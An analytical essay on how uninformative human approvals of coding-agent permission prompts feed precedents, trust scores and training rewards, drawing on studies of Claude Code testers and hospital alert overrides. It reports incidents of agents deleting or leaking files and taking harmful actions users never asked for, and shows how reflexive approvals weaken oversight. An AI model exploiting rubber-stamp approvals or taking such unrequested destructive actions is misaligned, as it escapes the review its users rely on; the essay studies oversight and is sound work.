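# Rubber-Stamp Approvals and the Systems That Learn from Them

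## What an approval can tell a system that learns from it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents ask a person for permission before some of these actions. An *approval* is the person's recorded yes, whether or not they examined the request. It is a *rubber-stamp approval* if they would have said yes whether the action was good or bad. Rubber-stamp approvals let the action go ahead and leave the same record as other approvals, which becomes a problem when software later treats that record as evidence.

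Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows an ordinary approval prompt with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can answer no, answer yes, answer yes and add "don't ask again" for commands that begin with `npm test`, or answer yes and switch to auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the developer's place. Auto mode is now the usual starting mode, according to Anthropic's page on permission modes, so this prompt mostly reaches people who have chosen Manual mode. If the developer says yes, the tests run. The developer may have read the command and thought about it, or may have just wanted to dismiss the prompt.

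### Where the click goes next

A system can reuse an approval most directly as a *precedent*, a past approval that permits later actions. If the developer chose "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. The rule covers `npm test` followed by any text. It also covers code the developer could not have read, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project currently defines as its test, and someone may change that script later.

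Some permission systems predict what a user would allow from what the user allowed before, which can be a looser use of precedent than a saved rule. This amounts to treating old approvals as consent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They object that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so it should not by itself count as evidence that the user wants the same answer next time.

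A second use is the *trust score*, a number that software computes from an agent's record and uses to decide how often the agent must ask. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that works roughly this way. After each decision by the developer, Hedwig updates a small statistical classifier whose inputs include the counts of earlier approvals and denials. Five approvals on a utility file make Hedwig less likely to ask about later changes to that file, while three denials on a more sensitive file make it more likely to ask. Approving one edit therefore affects whether a person sees the next one.

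The click can also affect the model's training. A *reward model* learns from human verdicts to score outputs, and developers then use its scores to train another model. Some systems skip the reward model and use the verdict directly. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a user who presses Tab to accept a code suggestion generates the record "accepted=True", which training uses as the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also infers approval from behaviour, and counts accepting a result and immediately adding a new requirement as "implicit approval". In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor describe converting user responses into reward signals and shipping a new version of their model as often as every five hours. They do not list permission clicks among those responses, so Cursor's loop resembles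 the `npm test` case but is not an example of it. It still raises the same worry. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that if training counts a tired person's approvals as success, it can come to favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

### The reviewer as an imperfect detector

How much any of these systems can learn from a yes depends on how the reviewer's verdicts line up with the requests. It helps to treat the reviewer as a detector of bad requests, one that makes mistakes in both directions. Three quantities describe the situation:

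- The *catch rate*, $c$, is the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses.
- The *false-refusal rate*, $f$, is the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses.
- The *base rate*, $b$, is the share of all requests that are bad, before anyone reviews them.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, uses the first two under their names from signal detection theory, hit rate and false-alarm rate. Neither rate is very useful alone. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion".

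The *likelihood ratio* of a verdict combines the two rates. It measures how much more often the reviewer gives that verdict on bad requests than on good ones. The reviewer approves a share $1-c$ of the bad requests and a share $1-f$ of the good ones, so

$$\text{LR(approval)} = \frac{1-c}{1-f}, \qquad \text{LR(refusal)} = \frac{c}{f}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the verdict that a request is bad equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. An approval from a useful reviewer has a ratio below 1, so it makes the request less likely to be bad. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

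In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are bad, a base rate of 2%. An attentive reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false-refusal rate of 5% refuses 16 of the 20 bad requests and 49 of the 980 good ones, and approves the remaining 935, of which 4 are bad. The likelihood ratio of an approval is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so the share of bad requests falls from 2% to about 0.4% among those approved. A refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, and about a quarter of the refused requests are bad.

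Suppose another reviewer refuses 5% of the same requests without regard to content. The catch rate and false-refusal rate are both 5%. The reviewer approves 950 requests, of which 19 (2%) are bad, the same share as before review. Both likelihood ratios are 1, so neither the approvals nor the refusals carry any information about the actions, even though the 50 refusals in the log make the reviewer look attentive.

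When false refusals are rare, $1-f$ is close to 1 and the ratio for an approval is roughly $1-c$. The information in an approval therefore depends almost entirely on the catch rate, which an approval log does not contain. Paid testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had a catch rate of 13.6%, and at that rate the ratio cannot be lower than 0.86.

Counting approvals does not get around this. Suppose a trust score estimates whether one kind of edit is acceptable, and five approvals come in. If each were an independent look by the attentive reviewer, together they would multiply the odds of "bad" by 0.21 five times, to about 0.0004 of their starting value. Five approvals from the other reviewer would leave the odds unchanged. Even the attentive reviewer's approvals are weaker evidence than 0.0004 suggests, because a problem that the prompt does not show the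 first time will usually be missing the next time too, which makes the five looks closer to one.

General caution doesn't fix this either. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues became warier after reading "horror stories" about agents, but that kind of wariness may just raise both $c$ and $f$. Signal detection theory separates readiness to refuse from the ability to tell good from bad, which it measures as $d' = \Phi^{-1}(c) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The attentive reviewer above has a $d'$ of about 2.5, while the indiscriminate one has a $d'$ of zero and would still have zero if they refused half of everything.

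### Approval rate is not approval quality

The two hypothetical reviewers approve 93.5% and 95% of requests. You can't tell from these rates which one is useless. A perfect reviewer, who refuses all 20 bad requests and nothing else, would approve 98%, more than either of them.

The overall approval rate is $b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-f)$, which depends on three unknowns. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A flawless reviewer would approve 97% if 3% of requests were bad, and so would a person who refuses 3% of requests at random. Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. By comparison, it reports that users reject 39% of plans, the outlines that Claude Code presents before starting work.

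That comparison shows that users can say no. It is weaker evidence about safety review, because users also reject plans to ask for better ones. The refusal option on that prompt is "No, keep planning", and it lets the user tell Claude what to change. A developer can reject a safe plan over taste, but would rarely reject `npm test` for that reason.

If the base rate of bad requests is known, an approval rate can show that a reviewer is missing many of them. Refusals of bad requests are only part of all refusals, so the catch rate (the share of bad requests refused) is at most the refusal rate divided by the base rate. If one request in ten is bad and the reviewer refuses 3% of all requests, the reviewer catches at most 30% of the bad ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the limiting case, in which an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not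 reviewing. Without a base rate, a system needs evidence from outside the approval log, such as known bad items or a statistical model of the reviewer.

### Four reasons for an empty yes

A low catch rate can have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The common term "approval fatigue" covers at least two of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses it for the state in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", which could describe a tired reviewer or a rested one who has stopped expecting problems.

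Fatigue proper builds up within a session. One interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues reads each request and calls the work exhausting. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the effect with a simulated reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some capacity, say 25 requests, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With the 5% false-refusal rate from the example above, this reviewer's approval has a likelihood ratio of 0 at the 25th request, 0.42 at the 45th and 0.84 from the 65th onward. Turan assumed the shape of the curve and did not fit it to people, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. But they show why a system that gives every click equal weight goes wrong even when the reviewer is conscientious. Breaks and shorter sessions help with this cause of rubber-stamping.

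Rest does not break the habit of approving requests, which forms over weeks of harmless prompts. The habit is partly reasonable, since a person who has seen two hundred safe requests has some grounds to expect another. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. People probably understate this about themselves. Any remedy has to change what reviewers see, either by removing pointless prompts or by making sure a bad one appears occasionally.

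Habit is hard to tell apart from trust that the agent has earned. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues consider earned trust, workload and habit as explanations, and favour habit because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That inference is weak because someone who finds fewer faults also writes fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality. The study's better evidence is that approval rose with the number of agent reviews a person had done, but hardly at all with the calendar date. If upgrades to the agents had caused the rise, approval should have risen with the date.

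Some approvals are uninformative because the prompt leaves out what the reviewer needs to know. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that catching an error depends on how detectable it is as well as on the overseer's ability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run `cargo build`, a routine command for compiling a program, on a project that contains a malicious component. The build secretly reads the user's SSH key, a login credential, and alters command-line settings. The prompt shows only the build command, so even a rested, suspicious expert would approve it.

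*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the prompt contributes. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send an innocent-looking file built from raw invoice rows. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them bad, with one of four prompt designs. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the study's counts.

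| What the prompt shows | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | LR of an approval | LR of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 | 5.7 |
| The user's original instruction and a full event log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 | 5.4 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | 5.4 |

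Better prompts made an approval considerably more informative, while a refusal remained about as informative as before. Most of the gain came from adding facts. The last step, which only rearranged them, has an uncertain effect, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. Bad requests are rare outside a study, so people would probably catch a smaller share of them there. The richer prompts also took more effort. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the fourth design, compared with 16.3 with the first, and participants rated the work as more demanding. More informative prompts could therefore make fatigue worse over a long day.

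The remaining cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect a reviewer who has all the facts and is handling the first request of the day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises two experiments on related effects. In one, people who saw a model's score anchored on it and decided no more accurately than without it. In the other, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Neither experiment involved an agent asking for permission, so applying the results to approvals requires some extrapolation.

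The standard countermeasure is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes among its conditions for effective review. A radiologist can do this with a scan, but it is hard to apply to an agent's request, because the request is the machine's recommendation and there is nothing to judge until it appears. The nearest equivalent may be for users to write down their limits before the agent starts, as the user with the invoices did. About half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues already set some constraints in advance.

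## Permission prompts in coding agents

The 13.6% catch rate comes from an experiment Anthropic published on August 7, 2026. A week later, the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so a classifier (the second model that reviews actions) took over most approvals. Anthropic wanted to show that the classifier would not let through more dangerous commands than users already do, so it had to measure how many dangerous commands people refuse.

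### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

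Testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the tester alone refused 6, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
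| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that ran both checks and stopped any command that either one flagged would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped on its own. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the ones it caught. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous. If so, a person catches fewer of a classifier's misses than their overall catch rate suggests.

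Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The 5% is a rough figure because it is based on few refusals. If testers never did better than 17% at any stage, the overall average of 13.6% means that at most about 28% of them met their dangerous command that late, and 5% of that group is only about 15 refusals. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the vendor randomised the timing. If it didn't, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start, and some of the apparent decline would be a difference between people.

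### Commands and plans in real use

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. About five months later the figure was 97%, which means the refusal rate had more than halved, from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Claude may have made fewer objectionable requests, or users may have grown more used to approving them. Different users may also be seeing the prompts, since auto mode was already available as an option.

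Both figures also exclude prompts that were suppressed. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and saved rules remove many more prompts. Users who are tired of reviewing can use either method to avoid prompts, so the 97% figure mostly describes people who still let them appear.

The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users examine plans more carefully than commands. With the same care for both, a reviewer might refuse 80% of the things they would object to if they understood them, and 1% of everything else. This reviewer would refuse 3% of commands if 2.5% of commands were objectionable, and 39% of plans if 48% of plans were. It is plausible that about half of all plans need changes, since a plan is a first draft of a whole task.

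Developers' accounts of why they interrupt agents fit this reading. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for interrupting, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had interrupted because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. A wrong direction first becomes visible in the plan, so even developers who never think about security would probably refuse many plans.

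People have other reasons to read plans. A plan arrives at a natural pause, while most permission prompts interrupt work in progress. The stakes are also higher because, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, one of the options for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode, so a single yes can decide both the plan and who reviews the actions that follow.

Even users who read a plan closely may not judge it independently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The experimenters randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the agent's preference was random, the agreement can't simply mean that the agent kept finding the better answer. A user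 who sends back two plans and accepts the third may still be choosing among approaches that the agent framed.

### What one click is worth

The testers' results supply a catch rate, but the likelihood ratio of an approval also needs a false-refusal rate, which Anthropic did not report for them. The 3% refusal rate in production can stand in for it. If dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work, nearly all of the refused commands must be harmless ones, so the share of harmless commands that users refuse is close to 3% too. For the testers as a whole this gives

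$$\text{LR(approval)} = \frac{1-0.136}{1-0.03} \approx 0.89, \qquad \text{LR(refusal)} = \frac{0.136}{0.03} \approx 4.5.$$

The table shows the same calculation for the early and late parts of a session. The last two columns are based on the assumption that 1% of all commands are dangerous before review.

| Stage of the session | Catch rate | LR of an approval | LR of a refusal | Dangerous share of approved commands | Dangerous share of refused commands |
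|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 0.86 | 5.7 | 0.86% | 5.4% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 0.89 | 4.5 | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.98 | 1.7 | 0.98% | 1.7% |

These ratios combine catch rates from paid testers doing study tasks with a false-refusal rate from Claude Code users doing their own work. This hardly matters for approvals, whose overall ratio stays between 0.86 and 0.91 for any false-refusal rate between 0 and 5%. It matters much more for refusals, because their ratio has the false-refusal rate in the denominator. A refusal's ratio would be nearly 14 at a false-refusal rate of 1%, but under 3 at 5%.

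The late row needs even more caution because its figures depend on people refusing harmless commands as often after 50 prompts as they did at the start. More likely, they refuse less of everything. If their false-refusal rate fell to 1%, a late refusal would have a ratio of 5, making it about as informative as an early one. A late approval would still have a ratio of 0.96. These data therefore support the claim that a system can learn very little from approvals, but they don't establish how much it can learn from a refusal late in a session.

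In terms of a trust score, each approval from the attentive reviewer in the earlier example has a ratio of 0.21. Matching one such approval takes about 13 approvals at the testers' overall rate, or about 75 at their late rate. These counts are too low, because they treat every approval as an independent review.

### Fatigue explains little of the failure

Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Their refusal rate then fell from 17% to 5%, which looks like fatigue. Had all of them kept to the early rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses, and most of the failure needs another explanation. Breaks and shorter sessions could recover those 36 at best. Some fatigue may already be present in the 17%, since "early" presumably covers more than the first prompt or two, and testers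 could also have brought a habit of approving from their other work.

People can often recognize when an agent's action goes beyond its task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people from outside the software industry to allow or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond them, for example by adding travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, so the likelihood ratio for overreach is 0.43 for an approval and about 10 for a refusal. They took about eight seconds per action. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved one of the seven overreaching actions, a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. On the other six, participants blocked 68%.

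Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the requests they saw were bad, which gave them good reason to stay alert, and they saw only 18 prompts, which left little time for a habit to form. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Overreach is also a milder category than danger, since an action can exceed the task without doing much harm. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which advantage mattered most, but they make it hard to argue that 13.6% reflects a fixed limit on human attention.

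According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the user the least information. Zhong and colleagues reproduce an example in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a small shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched the file for both words. The edit was harmless, but the user had to read the whole script to find that out. The prompt also offered to stop asking about any command beginning with `sed -i`, which edits files in place.

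Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or in which someone had found a way for that to happen. About 70% came from GitHub issues. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and had an agent label the full set, then reviewed its output. They found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 31 of these, the user had approved a prompt that did not make the command's effects clear. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no prompt to read. A few reports belong to both groups.

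The 80 are an extreme form of empty yes, in which one decision at the start covers every action that follows. Zhong and colleagues blame the volume of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session. Blanket approval can seem sensible at the time. One user of Cursor, another coding tool, disabled its deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. If a system logged each action in such a session as approved, a single decision could produce hundreds of data points.

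These counts can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because people file reports only when they notice damage and decide to write about it, and nobody posts about the dangerous command they refused. The two categories also have no obvious place for someone who approved a clear prompt without reading it, which people seldom admit in a bug report. Zhong and colleagues therefore document failures of information and of volume, while Anthropic's experiment, which used "clearly dangerous" commands, is better evidence about people who had the information on the screen and did not use it.

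### What developers report about themselves

Salerno and colleagues interviewed practitioners between June and August 2026, then used what the interviewees described to write the answer options for a survey. In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. Some said they look mainly at one part of the prompt, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

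Among respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, yet testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. This may be because the extra scrutiny starts too late. A developer has to notice that a request would delete something before deciding to look harder at it, and someone who skims may never notice.

Another possibility is that people misjudge their own attention. In the same survey, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully. A study of 12 people's everyday use of AI in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users can describe reduced oversight afterwards but may not recognise it as it happens. If people do misjudge their attention, surveys like the one on permissions understate the problem, and asking users whether they were paying attention isn't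 a reliable way to decide which approvals to count.

The interviews also showed that some people knowingly skip the review because they have decided it isn't worth the time, which has little to do with tiredness or unclear prompts. One practitioner described having three hours to deliver something and deciding to read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another objected that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Their approvals are still empty, and a clearer prompt would not help much because they don't intend to read it.

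Developers who know the risks don't seem to review agents' actions more carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. That figure is high because any one of the seven types counts. The rates for single types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, the share was 70%, compared with 43% among those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't make developers careless, and some other difference between the groups may explain the gap, but the result doesn't support the idea that a few more warnings would fix the problem.

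Careful developers may be relying on reviewing the agent's code rather than its permission prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code still often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code at the end is a reasonable way to catch bad code, but it can miss a command that deleted a database or read a password along the way, because that may leave no trace in the code. However, developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes, did report closer review of several sensitive types of action, including destructive commands.

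### How far the 13.6% can be trusted

The best reason to think that real users catch more than Anthropic's testers did is that the testers were not working in their own codebases. A tester loses nothing by approving the deletion of a stranger's files in a test environment. Some testers may have assumed that the environment was disposable, in which case approving was not a mistake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said that they are more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said that they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

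The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have pushed the result in either direction. People usually try harder when they are observed. But the testers did not know what the study measured, and if they thought it was their coding, they would have seen the prompts as obstacles to finishing the task.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This shows that harmful actions get past real users, but it is much weaker evidence about which mode is safer, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing actions personally for high-stakes changes to production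 systems, and people who follow that advice will have more dangerous sessions under manual approval however well they review.

Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the experiment measures how often the group noticed, not how reliable any individual reviewer is. Every tester may have had about a 14% chance of noticing, or about 14% of them may notice almost every time and the rest almost never. The decline over the session suggests that at least some people's attention varies, but the truth could lie anywhere between the two. The difference matters for a system that learns from one developer's approvals, because in the first case every approval is nearly worthless, while in the second a minority of users give useful ones. Anthropic allowed for such people in its March account, writing that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a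 regression".

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment to defend a change to its own product, and the commands came from a study it had commissioned. It designed the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so a test made up of clearly dangerous commands favors the classifier. The article also gives no false-refusal rate for the classifier or the people, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test. These points mainly weaken the classifier's 89% result. Obvious danger should make the task easier for people too, so the human figure is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

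The choice of testers could matter more. Anthropic's text describes them as "paid professional testers", but its chart caption calls them "paid developers", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison on his blog the next day. It is unclear from either description how well they could read a shell command. Willison accepted that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he wanted independent confirmation of the article's separate claims about attacks hidden in content that the agent reads.

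The case against relying on approvals would hold even if real users, working on their own files, caught three times as many dangerous commands as the 13.6% that the testers caught. At a 3% false-refusal rate, their approvals would have a likelihood ratio of 0.61, about the same as with the least informative prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If 1% of commands were dangerous before review, about 0.6% of the approved ones would still be dangerous.

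## Medication alerts in hospitals

For more than twenty years, medical researchers have studied how people respond to repeated warnings. When a physician orders a drug on a hospital computer, a *clinical decision support system* compares the order with the patient's record and a database of rules. It shows an alert if, for example, the drug interacts with something the patient already takes, or the dose is too high for someone with poor kidney function. Some alerts interrupt the physician and require a response, while passive alerts appear as text next to the order. The physician can accept the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or override it and go ahead.

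Overriding an alert is like approving an agent's request, because in both cases a person could have stopped an action but let it through. But the physician proposed the order, so taking an alert seriously means reconsidering their own decision, whereas a developer judges something the agent proposed. Alerts are also limited to orders that the rules flagged as suspicious, so bad orders should be more common among alerts than bad requests are among an agent's ordinary ones.

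An alert is *appropriate* if it points to a real problem for that patient. The catch rate is the share of appropriate alerts physicians accept, and the false-refusal rate is the share of inappropriate alerts they accept. Researchers can estimate both by having experts read patients' charts afterwards and judge whether overrides were right.

### How often clinicians override, and how often they should

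*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), an earlier review of 23 studies, found that the share of overrides judged appropriate depended heavily on the type of alert. Across the studies, experts judged 63% to 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, but 0% to 95% of interaction overrides. This spread probably reflects differences in the hospitals' alerts and the studies' criteria rather than careless grading, since the experts within each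 study usually agreed with each other. Whatever the cause, an override rate is as poor a measure of the quality of the decisions as an approval rate is.

"Will monitor" is among the most common reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts, but O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such answers offer little insight into alert fatigue. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where clinicians overrode 95% of alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%.

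Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed the charts for 382 passive alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) appropriate. They judged 92.4% of the physicians' responses appropriate, mostly because the physicians were right to ignore useless alerts. The researchers had chosen 20 types of medication alert that physicians often overrode, so the share of appropriate alerts in the hospital as a whole is probably higher than 7.3%.

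The physicians did much worse on the appropriate alerts, overriding 15 of 28, for a catch rate of 46%. Physicians can therefore respond correctly to 92% of alerts and still miss more than half of the real problems, because such problems are so rare among the alerts.

Park and colleagues also found that the hospital's log was misleading. It counted an alert as heeded if the physician dropped the order, but many physicians then placed the same order again. If an identical order within 48 hours counts as an override, at least 155 of the 182 alerts that the log classed as not overridden were overridden. The table shows how much this affects what can be learned from the responses. Its likelihood ratios are calculated from the study's counts, with six cases that the panel could not decide counted as not overridden.

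| Source of the verdict | Appropriate alerts among those overridden | Appropriate alerts among those not overridden | LR of an override | LR of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order log | 14 of 200 (7.0%) | 14 of 182 (7.7%) | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Chart review | 15 of 355 (4.2%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 0.56 | 12 |

The physicians' final decisions contained a fair amount of information, but the log captured almost none of it. These figures are rough because they depend on only 28 appropriate alerts and panel members often disagreed before discussing a case. Still, they show that a reviewer can be attentive even when the record is uninformative.

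Even clinicians who override almost every alert often have good reason to. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices. Experts judged 68.2% of a sample of their overrides appropriate, even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts. The other third included overrides of warnings about drug combinations that raised the risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

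Inappropriate overrides seem to hurt patients. Poly and colleagues cite an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, who found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones (an odds ratio of 6.14). The study was observational, so some of the difference may be because sicker patients needed riskier drugs.

By the same figures, at least 83 of every 100 inappropriate overrides led to no adverse event, so a system that learned only from harm would count most mistakes as successes. A hospital that scored overrides by patient outcomes would need many cases to tell a careless physician from a careful one.

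### What makes clinicians stop responding

The most common explanation for high override rates is *alert fatigue*, in which people give alerts less attention as they receive more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two versions of this idea in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The first, which they call cognitive overload, is that clinicians have more information than they can sort through to pick out what matters. The second, desensitisation, is that people respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it.

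The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of community health centres around New York City. The data contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine or a cancer screening, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The researchers calculated how often each clinician accepted alerts and compared this with the clinician's workload, patients and mix of alerts.

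The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit. This drop is relative, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, which the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits per year made no difference. Acceptance generally did not decline after a new reminder appeared. Of the six new reminders with enough data, only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a drop, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine.

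These results suggest that clinicians adjust to how useful their alerts usually are. If a quarter of reminders repeat something a clinician has already handled, it makes sense to give all of them less attention, on quiet days as well as busy ones. Ancker and colleagues compare this to probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it proves useful. If this is right, cutting repeats should help more than lightening clinicians' schedules.

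The evidence against the other explanations is weaker than it may look. Annual totals of patients and visits measure how much a clinician works in a year, but they don't show whether the clinician was rushed on a particular afternoon. The test for desensitisation covered only six reminders and 46 clinicians, and the clinics had used the same record system since 2003. Clinicians could have formed a habit of dismissing reminders years before and applied it to each new one from the first day, leaving no decline to detect. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. One result is also somewhat at odds with the overload explanation: clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients had more complicated conditions.

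A fall in acceptance was harder to detect for drug alerts because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them to begin with. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its later repeats for the same patient, and those who accepted it the first time still overrode 58.4%. Nearly a third of drug alerts were repeats, so a system that treated every override as a new judgement would often count one decision several times.

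Clinicians may be right to dismiss a repeated alert, so a drop in acceptance doesn't show that care got worse. Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review of alerts about warfarin, a blood thinner, in which the only factor that predicted inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts shown at the same time. This is better evidence that useless alerts make clinicians worse at judging the useful ones, and don't just lower the overall response rate.

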